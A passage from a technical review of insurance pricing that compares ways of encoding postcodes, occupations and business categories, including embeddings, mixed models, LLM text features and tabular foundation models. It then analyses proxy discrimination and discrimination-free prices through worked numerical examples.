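With two expected claims, the postcode's price depends almost entirely on its neighbours. This is sensible if risk changes gradually across the map. But if a river or a motorway separates the postcode from its neighbours and its true factor is 0.8, a factor of 1.17 overcharges its residents by 46%. Even in the last row, where the postcode has plenty of data, smoothing makes its price about 7% higher than the mixed model does. Keeping an ordinary random effect alongside the smoothed one reduces this error for large postcodes but does little for small ones, which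 have too few claims to show that they differ from their neighbours.

### Spatial embeddings from census data

Smoothing needs claims from nearby areas, so it is of little use to an insurer entering a new region. Blier-Wong, Baillargeon and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Representations in P&C Actuarial Science with Deep Neural Networks*, propose describing places with external data instead. They build their vectors from census data and list weather, crime and traffic as other possible sources. "P&C" stands for property and casualty, the American term for most non-life insurance.

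*Geographic ratemaking with spatial embeddings* (Blier-Wong, Cossette and colleagues, 2021) encodes location in two stages. A neural network first compresses the data about each place into a short vector, without using claims data. A simple pricing model, typically a GLM, then uses the vector's coordinates as rating variables.

The network is a convolutional autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer and learns to reconstruct the input from them, so those numbers have to summarise the input. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a grid of map cells. Nearby places have overlapping surroundings, so they get similar vectors.

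The GLM estimates one coefficient per coordinate from the whole portfolio, so it can price a place where the insurer has never had a customer. A model trained on data from Québec could make predictions for Ontario. The accuracy of these predictions depends on whether the new place resembles any in the training data. Toronto, for example, has little in common with Kuujjuaq, a remote village in northern Québec.

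Census data describe an area's residents and housing, but not its dangerous junctions. Two areas with the same vector get the same price unless the insurer adds a random effect for each area. The smoothness helps in most places but blurs sharp boundaries. The census variables also bring demographic information into the price, which raises fairness questions.

### Towns as a graph

Shi needs only a map. His method represents each of the 351 towns in Massachusetts as a node in a graph and links it to its two nearest neighbours. An algorithm called Node2Vec then takes many random walks along the links. It treats each walk as a sentence and each town as a word, and looks for vectors f that make towns on the same stretch of a walk likely to occur together:

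$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{\exp(f(u)^\top f(v))}{\sum_w \exp(f(u)^\top f(w))}$$

Each town gets a vector of ten numbers, and towns that share neighbours end up with similar vectors. A logistic regression then uses these numbers, along with the ordinary rating variables, to predict whether a policy has a claim. Shi also tried a simpler version that groups the towns into eight clusters by their vectors.

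The data are car insurance policies from 2006, of which 4.7% had a claim. Shi's fit statistics imply about 48,000 training policies, or roughly 140 per town. AUC is the probability that a random policy with a claim has a higher prediction than a random policy without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows results for a model fitted to 300 random towns and tested on the other 51.

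| Town variable | Training AUC | Test AUC, same towns | Test AUC, new towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.548 | 0.546 | 0.544 |
| One-hot | 0.640 | 0.568 | not possible |
| Ten-number vector | 0.574 | 0.589 | 0.579 |
| Eight clusters | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.556 |

One-hot encoding overfit badly, as expected. The vectors did best on both tests and raised the AUC for new towns by 0.035. The clusters achieved only about a third of that gain, although Shi concludes that they keep the essential information.

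These results come from single random splits. The first test set contains only about 560 claims, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.013. The vectors also scored higher on the test data than on the training data, which is probably luck. Shi didn't compare the vectors with a random effect for each town, which would have been a stronger baseline than one-hot encoding. The test on new towns is easier than pricing in a new state would be, because the 51 towns were scattered among towns with known claims.

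The quality of the graph depends on how areas are linked. Linking all areas that share a boundary ignores their size, and a large rural area may have little in common with the far side of its neighbour. Linking only the nearest neighbours can split the graph into separate pieces, as happened with some census tracts in Shi's Wisconsin example. No walk crosses from one piece to another, so the vectors contain no information about how far apart the pieces are.

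### Business categories as text

A text encoder can turn the name of an occupation or type of business into numbers without any claims data. Dong and Quan worked with 13,287 business categories collected from websites, and many of the categories were near-duplicates.

An earlier version of the model encoded each name with word2vec, which gives every word a fixed vector, and sorted the names into 24 clusters. This put one-star and five-star hotels in the same cluster, although their risks may be very different. It also put "AC Service & Repair" and "AC Service & Repairs" in different clusters.

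Dong and Quan replaced the clusters with a newer encoder, BGE-M3, which takes context into account and produces 1,024 numbers per name. They reduced these to 24 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. LightGBM then predicted claims costs from the 24 numbers and 537 other variables.

| Business category | Test Gini | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
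|---|---|---|---|
| 24 clusters | 0.37 | 5,198.57 | 1,181.47 |
| 24 numbers from the encoder | 0.38 | 5,162.89 | 1,177.69 |

The two errors fell by 0.7% and 0.3%. None of the 24 numbers was among the model's 25 most important variables, probably because the other 537 already describe the business in detail. The new version was better at predicting small losses but slightly worse at large ones. Dong and Quan didn't test a model without the category or one with shrunken target codes, so the gain over simpler methods is unknown. Spelling also still affects the new encoder, which placed "A/C" and "AC" further apart than Dong and Quan expected.

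### Whole policies as text

In *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) write out the entire policy as text, including the driver's age, the region and the vehicle brand. A large language model converts this description into 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to between 12 and 192. A Poisson GLM then uses these to predict claim frequency. The language model never produces a price, and the same description always gives the same numbers.

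These experiments used the French motor data, with 100,000 policies for testing. The table shows the Poisson deviance. The Credibility Transformer experiments split the data differently, so their figures aren't comparable with these.

| Training policies | GLM with 48 hand-built variables | GLM with 12 numbers from Gemini | GLM with 192 numbers from Qwen3-8B | XGBoost with the hand-built variables |
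|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2080 | 0.3659 | no usable fit | not reported |
| 10,000 | 0.3371 | 0.3180 | 0.3386 | not reported |
| 50,000 | 0.3218 | 0.3195 | 0.3153 | 0.3188 |
| 500,000 | 0.3211 | 0.3194 | 0.3120 | 0.3145 |

The gain is very large with 500 policies, but the baseline performs very badly there because it estimates 48 coefficients from about 27 claims without shrinkage. With 500,000 policies, the best text version beats the GLM by 2.8%, and XGBoost without text beats it by 2.1%. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko also retrained a smaller Qwen model so that policies with similar claim frequencies got similar vectors. Combined with the hand-built variables, these vectors lowered the deviance to 0.3094, 3.6% below the GLM.

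It isn't clear that the language model's knowledge of regions and brands contributed to this. The deviance of one version fell from 0.3229 to 0.3199 when Blier-Wong and Kusmenko removed the region from the description, and to 0.3219 when they removed the brand instead. The gains may come mostly from interactions and nonlinear effects of variables such as driver age, which XGBoost can also find. The French data also have too few regions and brands to test whether the method helps with rare levels.

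The wording of the description also affects accuracy. Six ways of writing the same facts gave deviances from 0.3206 to 0.3279 with 500,000 training policies, a spread nearly as large as the best untrained model's advantage over the GLM. Phrases such as "high-density urban area" worked better than bare numbers. Adding even an irrelevant field to the text changes the predicted claim frequency, so an insurer would have to settle on a template before fitting the model.

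## Which encodings predict best

In most published comparisons, shrinkage improves predictions when levels have little data. The best form of shrinkage varies between comparisons, and on insurance data the better methods differ only slightly.

### Simulated claims with 100 levels

Avanzi and colleagues ran the broadest actuarial comparison, with eleven models. Six are GLMs or boosted trees that ignore the high-cardinality variable, one-hot encode it or use mixed-model codes. The other five are a GLMM, GPBoost, GLMMNet, a neural network with entity embeddings, and boosted trees that reuse those embeddings.

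The version published in 2024 has four simulated settings. Each has 5,000 training cases, 2,500 test cases, 100 levels and 50 repetitions. The outcome depends on a random effect for the level and a nonlinear function of five other variables. The basic setting has normally distributed outcomes and little noise. The other three add skewed outcomes, more noise, or both plus uneven level sizes.

GLMMNet and the embedding network predicted best in all four settings. The embedding network did better than GLMMNet in the basic setting but worse in the two noisy ones. GPBoost and boosted trees with mixed-model codes came next, well ahead of the GLMs and the GLMM, which can't fit the nonlinear function. Boosted trees with one-hot columns, however, did slightly worse than a GLM in the two settings with little noise.

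Avanzi and colleagues ranked the models differently in their 2023 preprint. Boosting had the best probabilistic scores in the two noisiest of its six settings, and GLMMNet beat the embedding network in all 50 runs of the basic setting. Both results reversed in the published version, so the order of the leading methods seems to depend a good deal on how they are set up and trained.

The simulations are also easier than many pricing problems. Each level has about 50 training cases when the levels are equal in size. In the basic setting, the level effects vary as much as the noise, so the credibility constant k is 1 and a level with 50 cases has a credibility weight of 0.98. In the noisy setting with equal-sized levels, k is 16 and the weight is 0.76. With the k of 250 policy-years from the earlier postcode example, 50 policy-years would get a weight of 0.17. The simulations contain no interactions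 between the level and the other variables, which suits GLMMNet.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The main measure in this comparison is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which evaluates a whole predicted distribution instead of a single number:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

F(z) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and the indicator is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

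Suppose a claim is equally likely to cost £1,000 or £3,000. If a forecast gives each amount a probability of 50%, its cumulative probability is off by 0.5 everywhere between them, so it scores 0.5² × 2,000 = 500 whichever occurs. A forecast of exactly £3,000 scores 0 half the time and 2,000 the other half, or 1,000 on average. A model therefore gets a lower, better score when it represents uncertainty correctly.

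It also shows why noisy data produce small gaps. For normal outcomes, the best possible score is proportional to the standard deviation of whatever the model can't predict. Perfect knowledge of the level effects would lower that score by 29% in the basic simulation. In the noisy simulation, where the noise has four times the standard deviation of the level effects, it would lower the score by only 3%, and no encoding could lower it further.

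### Australian commercial property claims

Avanzi and colleagues also used 27,351 building and contents claims that a large Australian insurer recorded from small and medium-sized businesses between 2010 and 2015. They trained the models on 90% of the claims and tested them on the rest. Occupation has more than 300 levels, so the average level has at most about 90 claims.

The table shows the CRPS on the test claims under two assumptions about claim sizes. The lognormal model treats the logarithm of the claim as normally distributed, and the loggamma model treats it as gamma distributed, which allows for more very large claims.

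| Model | CRPS, lognormal | CRPS, loggamma |
|---|---|---|
| GLM with one-hot columns | 0.7931 | 0.8557 |
| GLMM | 0.7666 | 0.7629 |
| Boosted trees with mixed-model codes | 0.7666 | 0.7626 |
| Boosted trees with embeddings | 0.7665 | 0.7629 |
| Network with embeddings | 0.7624 | 0.7600 |
| GLMMNet | 0.7681 | 0.7706 |
| GLMMNet with an extra penalty on its weights | 0.7626 | 0.7600 |

The GLMM differs from the GLM mainly in pooling the occupations, which lowers the score by 3.3% in the lognormal version. Replacing the GLMM with the best neural network lowers it by only another 0.5%.

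That last gap is too small to settle which pooled method is best. In the preprint, the embedding network scored 0.7666, the same as the GLMM. Its published score is 0.0042 lower, and that change accounts for its entire lead over the GLMM. The results also come from a single split with about 2,700 test claims.

Insurers should be careful about applying these results to prices. The models predict the final cost of claims that customers have reported, and they use the cause of the loss, which nobody knows when the policy is sold. The CRPS is also on the logarithmic scale, so the largest claims affect it much less than they affect the average cost that a premium must cover.

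### A benchmark across 24 datasets

Pargent and colleagues had less stake in the result because they were not proposing a new model. In 2022 they compared seven encodings across five algorithms: penalised linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and support vector machines. The 24 datasets had between 736 and 1.2 million rows, and the largest categorical variable in each had between 14 and 30,114 levels.

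Mixed-model codes with five folds ranked first for every algorithm except support vector machines. Using ten folds often did not improve on five. Integer codes did surprisingly poorly with gradient boosting. Ranger's built-in treatment of categories ranked below every encoding, ahead only of removing the high-cardinality variables.

The advantage depended on the data:

- On nine datasets with a medium to high number of levels, target encoding was clearly better than the traditional methods.
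- On the 13 datasets with the fewest levels, the traditional methods kept up. On nine of these, no encoding differed significantly from any other, or from removing the variables.
- On the two datasets with the most levels, target encoding without strong regularisation overfit severely.

One of the datasets comes from the Brazilian insurer Porto Seguro, and removing its high-cardinality variables made little difference. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence for using shrunken target codes by default than for expecting large gains in any particular portfolio. It includes no neural networks and no tests on claim counts with exposure.

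Encoding each level as a single number can also lose information that matters for prediction. Target encoding, which replaces each level with an average of its outcomes, performed badly in the simulations that Simchoni and Rosset used to test MMbeddings. The outcome in those simulations depended on ten hidden numbers per level, which interacted with the other variables, and one average can't represent them all.

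### Boosting and networks with random effects

*A Comparison of Machine Learning Methods for Data with High-Cardinality Categorical Variables* (Sigrist, 2023) covers the models that Pargent and colleagues left out. It uses eight datasets from outside insurance, on subjects such as Airbnb prices, film ratings and imports. Some have very few rows per level. The Airbnb data, for example, have 50,000 rows and 39,000 hosts.

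For each dataset, he calculated how far each method's mean squared error exceeded the lowest one. The first column of figures gives his averages over seven datasets, because he lacked results for some methods on the eighth. Two of the seven, on shop sales and imports, follow the same levels over time. The last column gives the averages without those two, calculated from his published errors.

| Method | Average gap, seven datasets | Average gap, without the two that follow levels over time |
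|---|---|---|
| GPBoost | 7% | 2% |
| Neural network with random effects | 17% | 9% |
| LightGBM with native splits | 17% | 6% |
| CatBoost | 45% | 4% |
| Linear mixed model | 48% | 35% |
| LightGBM with integer codes | 111% | 15% |
| Neural network with embeddings | 189% | 36% |

GPBoost comes first with or without the two datasets, but they account for most of the largest gaps. On both, Sigrist gave the random-effects models a separate time trend for each level, so shrinking level averages doesn't fully explain their advantage there. Without these datasets, CatBoost and LightGBM's native splits are within a few percentage points of GPBoost.

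Integer codes did worse than native splits on average, and Sigrist notes that this contradicts the advice in LightGBM's documentation. The comparison did not include mixed-model codes.

Embeddings came last here but were among the best models in the Australian study. The amount of data per level probably explains much of the difference, since embeddings without a penalty overfit rare levels. The rankings may also depend on who ran the study, since Sigrist developed GPBoost, Avanzi and colleagues developed GLMMNet, and each study ranked its own method at or near the top. Avanzi and colleagues mention that GPBoost's Python version, with slightly different tuning, did better than the R version in their published results, but still not as well as the two networks.

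Sigrist tested only continuous outcomes. For counts, *Subject-specific Deep Neural Networks for Count Data with High-cardinality Categorical Features* (2023) tested a Poisson network with gamma-distributed random effects. In simulations where the levels differed, this network predicted best, even when the true effects followed a normal distribution rather than a gamma. When the levels didn't differ, it predicted about as well as a network that ignored them, so the shrinkage did little harm to accuracy.

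### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer research still uses shrunken target codes. *TabPrep* (2026), which prepares variables automatically, includes an out-of-fold version and cites earlier evidence that these codes are consistently strong baselines for variables with many levels.

General rankings of machine learning models are a limited guide to how well a model handles postcodes. *STRABLE* (2026) points out that several widely used collections of test datasets exclude high-cardinality variables by design. One collection removes every categorical variable with more than 20 levels. A model can therefore rank first without having been tested on a variable like postcode.

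This matters for tabular foundation models, which have attracted much of the recent attention. One of them, TabPFN, is a Transformer trained on millions of synthetic datasets. To price a new policy, it takes that policy and the insurer's past policies and their claims as input, and predicts the outcome without further training.

*Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026) compares two versions of TabPFN with a GLM and XGBoost on French and Belgian motor data, with about 678,000 and 163,000 policies respectively. The table shows the deviance for claim frequency (Poisson) and claim severity (gamma), averaged over five folds. For frequency, version 2.6 used 100,000 past policies, its maximum, and version 3 used the whole training set.

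| Model | Frequency, France | Frequency, Belgium | Severity, France | Severity, Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.296 | 0.551 | 1.755 | 2.046 |
| XGBoost | 0.344 | 0.583 | 1.598 | 2.055 |
| TabPFN 2.6 | 0.379 | 0.563 | 1.654 | 2.092 |
| TabPFN 3 | 0.343 | 0.626 | 1.737 | 2.041 |

The GLM was best for frequency on both datasets. TabPFN was competitive for severity, which has far less data. This gives some support to the suggestion in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) that the approach may suit small and niche portfolios. But the French severity results varied widely between folds, largely because of one outlier.

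TabPFN has no built-in way to make expected claims proportional to exposure, so Deprez and colleagues had to supply exposure as an ordinary variable. This may partly explain its poor result for frequency. TabPFN was also much slower than the other models, taking up to several minutes to predict a fold. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) likewise concludes that strong results on general benchmarks don't yet establish a consistent advantage in insurance pricing.

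The GLM's large lead over XGBoost is less convincing because Deprez and colleagues took XGBoost's settings from an earlier study without tuning them. In the experiments by Blier-Wong and Kusmenko, XGBoost beat a GLM on the same French data. Deprez and colleagues also did not compare encodings, since both models used one-hot columns for unordered categories.

### Why the French motor data test encodings weakly

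The French dataset, freMTPL2, is a standard test for new pricing models because it is large and publicly available. But its categorical variables have at most 22 levels, and even the small levels have a lot of data. The 11 smallest regions average over 2,700 policy-years each. If k were 250 policy-years, such a region would have a credibility weight of about 0.92. Shrinkage would hardly change its price, so one-hot encoding and a mixed model should perform almost equally well.

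If the same exposure were spread evenly over 10,000 postcodes, each would have 30 policy-years and a weight of 0.11, and the choice of encoding would matter much more. A new model's success on the French data mainly shows that it handles numerical variables and interactions well. Padayachy and colleagues apply a light penalty in Tab-TRM to shrink the vectors of rarely used levels, but whether that penalty would be strong enough for postcodes can't be tested on the French data.

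More suitable insurance data exist, but insurers rarely publish them. Avanzi and colleagues had to remove the numbers from some chart axes to protect the Australian insurer's confidentiality, and other researchers can't rerun the case study. Anyone can run a simulation, but the results depend on the designer's assumptions about the levels.

Some public data from other fields come closer to the problem. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) uses 590,540 records, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and one of its variables has 13,553 levels. Each level has an average of 44 records and 1.5 frauds, which is about as sparse as claims in a small postcode. Such data can test how an encoder handles rare levels, but not how it handles exposure or claim size.

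### What a portfolio-wide score hides

Most of these comparisons rank models by average error over all test cases, so levels with little exposure barely affect the result. Suppose an insurer covers 100 occupations. Eighty have a true claim frequency of 0.10, and the other twenty have a frequency of 0.20 but together make up only 1% of the exposure. A model that predicts 0.10 for everyone charges the rare occupations half their expected cost. With one-year policies, this raises the expected Poisson deviance by only 0.16%, from 0.4763 to 0.4771. Overpricing every policy by 9% would raise it by about the same amount.

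Avanzi and colleagues therefore also report a per-level error, which compares the average outcome in each level with the average prediction:

$$\text{Per-level error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\left(\bar y_j - \bar{\hat y}_j\right)^2}$$

Here q is the number of levels, and each level counts equally, however few policies it has. The two models in the example are equally good by deviance, but their per-level errors differ. If chance is ignored, the error is 0.045 for the model that underprices the rare occupations and 0.011 for the one that overprices every policy by 9%.

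The ranking in the Australian case study also depended on the measure. In the lognormal version, GLMMNet without the extra penalty had the worst CRPS of the pooled models but the lowest per-level error, at 0.389. Boosted trees with embeddings matched the GLMM on CRPS but had a higher per-level error (0.414 compared with 0.398). The one-hot GLM was worst on both measures, with a per-level error of 0.457.

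An insurer has to calculate this measure on new data, because a one-hot GLM with its standard link function exactly reproduces each level's total on the data used to fit it. Its per-level error on that data is therefore zero, even if the prices are badly overfitted.

On new data, the problem is that the levels of most interest have the fewest claims. The Australian test set averages about nine claims per occupation, and many occupations have fewer. Chance in the test claims would therefore produce some per-level error even if the predictions were perfect.

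Comparing actual with predicted claims for groups of levels with similar exposure reduces this noise. In the example, the group of rare occupations would have twice as many claims as predicted. But errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, so a model could overcharge half the rare occupations, undercharge the other half and still appear accurate.

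## How postcode and occupation stand in for protected characteristics

Postcode and occupation can act as proxies for protected characteristics. Where people live may give some indication of their ethnicity, and occupation often reflects gender (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026, *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*). If the groups also have different claims costs, a model that excludes ethnicity and sex can still charge people partly according to them. This differs from using ethnicity or sex directly to set prices, and from one group paying more than another on average.

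### Direct discrimination, proxy discrimination and unequal prices

Let Y be the claims cost of a policy, X the permitted variables, such as postcode, and D the protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. The most accurate price uses both:

$$\mu(x,d) = E[Y \mid X=x, D=d]$$

Actuaries call this the best-estimate price. It discriminates directly, because two people who differ only in ethnicity pay different amounts.

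The obvious remedy is to drop D and predict cost from X alone, which gives the unaware price. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, write it as

$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

where P(d | x) is the share of group d among policyholders with permitted variables x. The price for a postcode is therefore an average of the group-specific costs, weighted by that postcode's own mix of groups. The insurer needn't know anyone's ethnicity for this to happen, or intend it, because the claims data already reflect the mix. Proxy discrimination is the dependence of the price on these local weights.

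The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for every policyholder:

$$h^*(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d)$$

Here P*(d) is usually the group's share of the whole portfolio. A person's own group doesn't affect the price, but the insurer generally needs data on D to calculate that price.

*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal test for proxy discrimination. The test compares two portfolios with the same costs for each kind of policyholder, the same number of people in each group and the same number in each postcode. They differ only in which groups live where. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives each postcode the same price in both portfolios.

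Demographic parity requires the prices people pay to have the same distribution in every protected group, so pricing violates it whenever one group pays more on average, whatever the reason.

### Two postcodes

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of policyholders in two postcodes, North and South.

| | Cost, group 0 | Cost, group 1 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 600 | 80% |
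| South | 300 | 500 | 10% |

The unaware price is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = 560 in North and 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 500 = 320 in South. Group 1 makes up 45% of the whole portfolio, so the discrimination-free price is 0.55 × 400 + 0.45 × 600 = 490 in North and 0.55 × 300 + 0.45 × 500 = 390 in South.

People in either group cost 100 more in North than in South, so the discrimination-free prices also differ by 100. The unaware prices differ by 240 because region also acts as a proxy for group. People in group 1 cost 200 more than people in group 0, and group 1's share is 70 percentage points higher in North, which adds 0.7 × 200 = 140 to the gap.

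If the insurer merges the two postcodes, everyone pays 440. This removes the 140 due to proxying, but also the real difference of 100.

| Price | North | South | Average paid by group 0 | Average paid by group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 400 or 600 | 300 or 500 | 318 | 589 |
| Unaware | 560 | 320 | 364 | 533 |
| Discrimination-free | 490 | 390 | 408 | 479 |
| Merged postcodes | 440 | 440 | 440 | 440 |

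The averages in the first row also equal each group's actual average cost. All four sets of prices raise the same total here, although discrimination-free prices don't always.

When postcode acts as a proxy for group, the extra charge falls on people who live among group 1, whichever group they belong to. A member of group 0 in North costs 400 to insure but pays 560, while a member of group 1 in South costs 500 and pays 320.

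Lindholm and colleagues show that proxying occurs only if the permitted variables help to predict the group and the groups differ in cost among people with the same values of those variables. If group 1 made up 45% of both postcodes, the unaware and discrimination-free prices would be identical. They would also be identical if both groups cost the same within each postcode, even under complete segregation. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes, evidence that postcode predicts ethnicity shows only that proxying is possible, not how much of it a given price contains.

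A machine learning model does not necessarily proxy for protected status when that status predicts cost. The view that it inevitably will, described in a report from the Actuaries Institute, is slightly too strong. Suppose telematics data (records of how a car is driven) predict accidents so well that knowing the driver's sex adds nothing. Sex alone would still predict cost, but inferring it would not improve the predictions of a model that already uses the telematics data.

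### Passing one test and failing another

The discrimination-free price in the example fails demographic parity. Group 1 pays 479 on average and group 0 pays 408, because most of group 1 lives in the more expensive postcode. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) has a similar example, in which religion and driving record are correlated only because they share a cause. A price based on driving record then differs on average between religions, although religion does not influence accidents.

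The reverse can also happen. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case with three numerical variables, each measured from its average. Cost is 2X₁ − 3D, so X₂ has no effect on it. But X₁ and X₂ are both correlated with D, and the best guess of D from the two of them is (X₁ + X₂)/3. The unaware price is therefore

$$2X_1 - (X_1 + X_2) = X_1 - X_2$$

X₁ and X₂ are equally correlated with D, so the correlation cancels in their difference and the price satisfies demographic parity. But X₂ affects the price only because it helps predict D, which is proxy discrimination.

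Proxying can also hide a real difference in risk between postcodes. Suppose group 0 costs 300 in North and 440 in South, and group 1 costs 500 in North and 640 in South, with the same population shares as before. The unaware price is 460 in both postcodes, although each group costs 140 more in South. The discrimination-free prices are 390 in North and 530 in South. Group 1 then pays 406 on average and group 0 pays 505, so removing the proxying creates a gap between groups that both paid 460 under the unaware price.

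Whether the flat price of 460 counts as proxy discrimination depends on the definition. Under the 2024 test it does, because the method would produce different prices if the groups were spread evenly. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, give a newer definition, under which a price avoids proxy discrimination if it has the form

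$$\pi(x) = c + \sum_d v_d\,\mu(x,d)$$

The constant c and the weights v must be the same for everyone, and the weights can't be negative or add up to more than one. A flat price passes with all the weights at zero, because it doesn't distinguish between policyholders. An auditor can apply this newer test without knowing how the insurer calculated its prices.

A price can satisfy demographic parity and still discriminate directly. Côté and colleagues describe a "corrective premium" that uses each person's group to make the price distributions match across groups.

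Parity also depends on who an insurer's customers are. An insurer that charged 490 in North and 390 in South would pass if group 1 made up 45% of its customers in each postcode, but a competitor with the same prices would fail with the 80% and 10% shares. Lindholm and colleagues consider this hard to explain to customers.

### Why finer categories reveal more

Suppose the insurer now splits each postcode in half. Group 1 makes up 100% of one half of North and 60% of the other, and 20% of one half of South and 0% of the other. Each group's cost is the same in both halves of a postcode. The split therefore adds no information about the risk of living there, but it still changes the unaware prices.

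| Geographic detail | Unaware prices | Gap between the groups' average prices | Typical distance from the best-estimate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 0 | 139 |
| Two postcodes | 560, 320 | 170 | 71 |
| Four half-postcodes | 600, 520, 340, 300 | 190 | 63 |
| Areas with one group each | 600, 400, 500, 300 | 271 | 0 |

The last column is the root mean square distance. Lindholm and colleagues point out that the unaware price should get closer to the best-estimate price as the permitted variables reveal more about the group. With two groups, the squared distance within an area is

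$$\big(\mu(x,1)-\mu(x,0)\big)^2\,p(1-p)$$

where p is the share of group 1. For a given cost difference it is largest when the area is evenly mixed and zero when everyone belongs to the same group. In the last row of the table, the insurer charges exactly what it would if it used ethnicity openly.

Going from two areas to four makes the prices more accurate, and all of that improvement comes from inferring group membership. In a benchmark that ranks encodings by prediction error, it would look the same as any other improvement.

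Combining variables, like splitting them, makes group membership easier to predict. The odds that a resident of North belongs to group 1 are 4 to 1. If the resident also has an occupation that is three times as common in group 1 as outside it, and occupation is unrelated to postcode within each group, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), in *A fair price to pay*, accordingly regard proxy discrimination as especially prevalent when powerful algorithms have many permitted variables.

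Very fine categories also make the discrimination-free price harder to calculate, because the calculation needs a cost for every group in every category. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a "girls college degree" as a level of education. No man has one, so the insurer can't estimate from the data what such a man would cost. Small postcodes can have the same problem by chance. If group 1 makes up 10% of an area and each postcode has 20 policyholders, about 12% of the postcodes will contain no one from group 1. The insurer can assume that the groups differ in those postcodes by as much as they do elsewhere, but it can't check that assumption.

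### Occupation and sex

Suppose car insurance costs an average of 500 for men and 400 for women in every occupation. Women make up 90% of nursery workers and 10% of roofers, and the two occupations have equal numbers of policyholders. An insurer whose model includes occupation but not sex would charge nursery workers 410 and roofers 490. Occupation doesn't affect cost, so the whole difference of 80 comes from its use as a proxy for sex, and the discrimination-free price is 450 for both. Leaving sex out of the model reduces the price difference between a typical nursery worker, who is a woman, and a typical roofer, who is a man, by only a fifth. A female roofer pays 90 more than the average cost for women, and a male nursery worker pays 90 less than the average cost for men.

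Real occupations often affect risk directly, so their own effect overlaps with their effect as proxies. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with smoking in an invented health insurance portfolio. Women make up 45% of the portfolio but 85% of the smokers, and they claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. Under the unaware price, which leaves out sex, smokers appear to claim 30% more often than non-smokers. Applying the same gender weights to everyone reduces the difference to 9%. Smoking remains a legitimate rating variable, but most of its apparent effect came from sex.

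Lindholm and colleagues think insurers may be able to avoid unequal average prices in property insurance by recruiting a balanced portfolio. In commercial accident insurance this may be impossible, because men and women do different jobs.

### Should prices follow expected cost?

In the traditional actuarial view, a fair price equals expected cost. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2023), in *Causal Inference and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, quote the Casualty Actuarial Society's 1988 principle that a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of the risk's expected future costs. The unaware price is defensible on this view because people in North do cost 560 on average, and if they pay less, others must pay more. Under the discrimination-free price, group 0 pays an average of 408 for cover that costs 318.

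Adverse selection strengthens this argument. If a rival charging 320 took the customers in South, an insurer with discrimination-free prices would be left with the customers in North, where it would collect 490 for policies that cost 560. The insurer could therefore lose money by removing the proxying unless its competitors had to do the same.

But the cost principle supports the best-estimate price. Nobody in North has an expected cost of 560, since members of group 0 cost 400 and members of group 1 cost 600. If insurers may not use ethnicity, the expected cost depends on which other variables they record. The same member of group 1 in North would pay 440 with no geographic detail, 560 with two postcodes and 600 with areas that each contain only one group. Each price is the expected cost given the available data, so the principle alone can't determine which is fair.

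The opposing view is that people shouldn't pay more because they belong to a group or live among its members. In The European Actuary's *Actuarial ethics and the future of the profession* (2024), the actuarial researcher Arthur Charpentier grants that it sounds fair to charge more to people who take more risks. He adds that being a higher risk isn't always a choice, and that economists introduced the term "actuarial fairness" to describe efficiency. Nobody chooses their ethnicity, and some residents of North may not be able to afford to move.

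Some people go further and argue for solidarity. *That's Not Fair* (Chalkias, 2025) describes this as members of an insurance pool sharing risk similarly, because the approach treats disasters as accidents that are no individual's fault. Solidarity supports equal average premiums for each group, or even the flat price of 440. But under the flat price, members of group 0 in South pay 440 for cover that costs 300, and the price no longer reflects the real difference in risk between the postcodes.

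*Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Hardy, 2023) contrasts insurance as an economic commodity with insurance as a social good. That distinction probably explains some of the disagreement. The case for solidarity is stronger in compulsory motor insurance than in yacht insurance, which people can easily do without.

### When a postcode effect is legitimate

A possible compromise is to let postcode affect the price only to the extent that living there causes claims. North might have busier junctions or more car theft, for example. Côté and colleagues prefer the term "proxy effects" to "proxies" because the same variable can have both a legitimate effect and a proxy effect.

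The discrimination-free price matches this idea under certain assumptions. Suppose that ethnicity can affect both where people live and what they cost, that postcode affects cost, and that no unrecorded factor affects both postcode and cost. Lindholm and colleagues prove that the price then equals the expected cost if the insurer could assign policyholders to a postcode without regard to who they are:

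$$E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x)] = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d)$$

The "do" means setting X to x by intervention instead of observing that X equals x. In the two-postcode example, living in North causes 100 of the gap but not the other 140.

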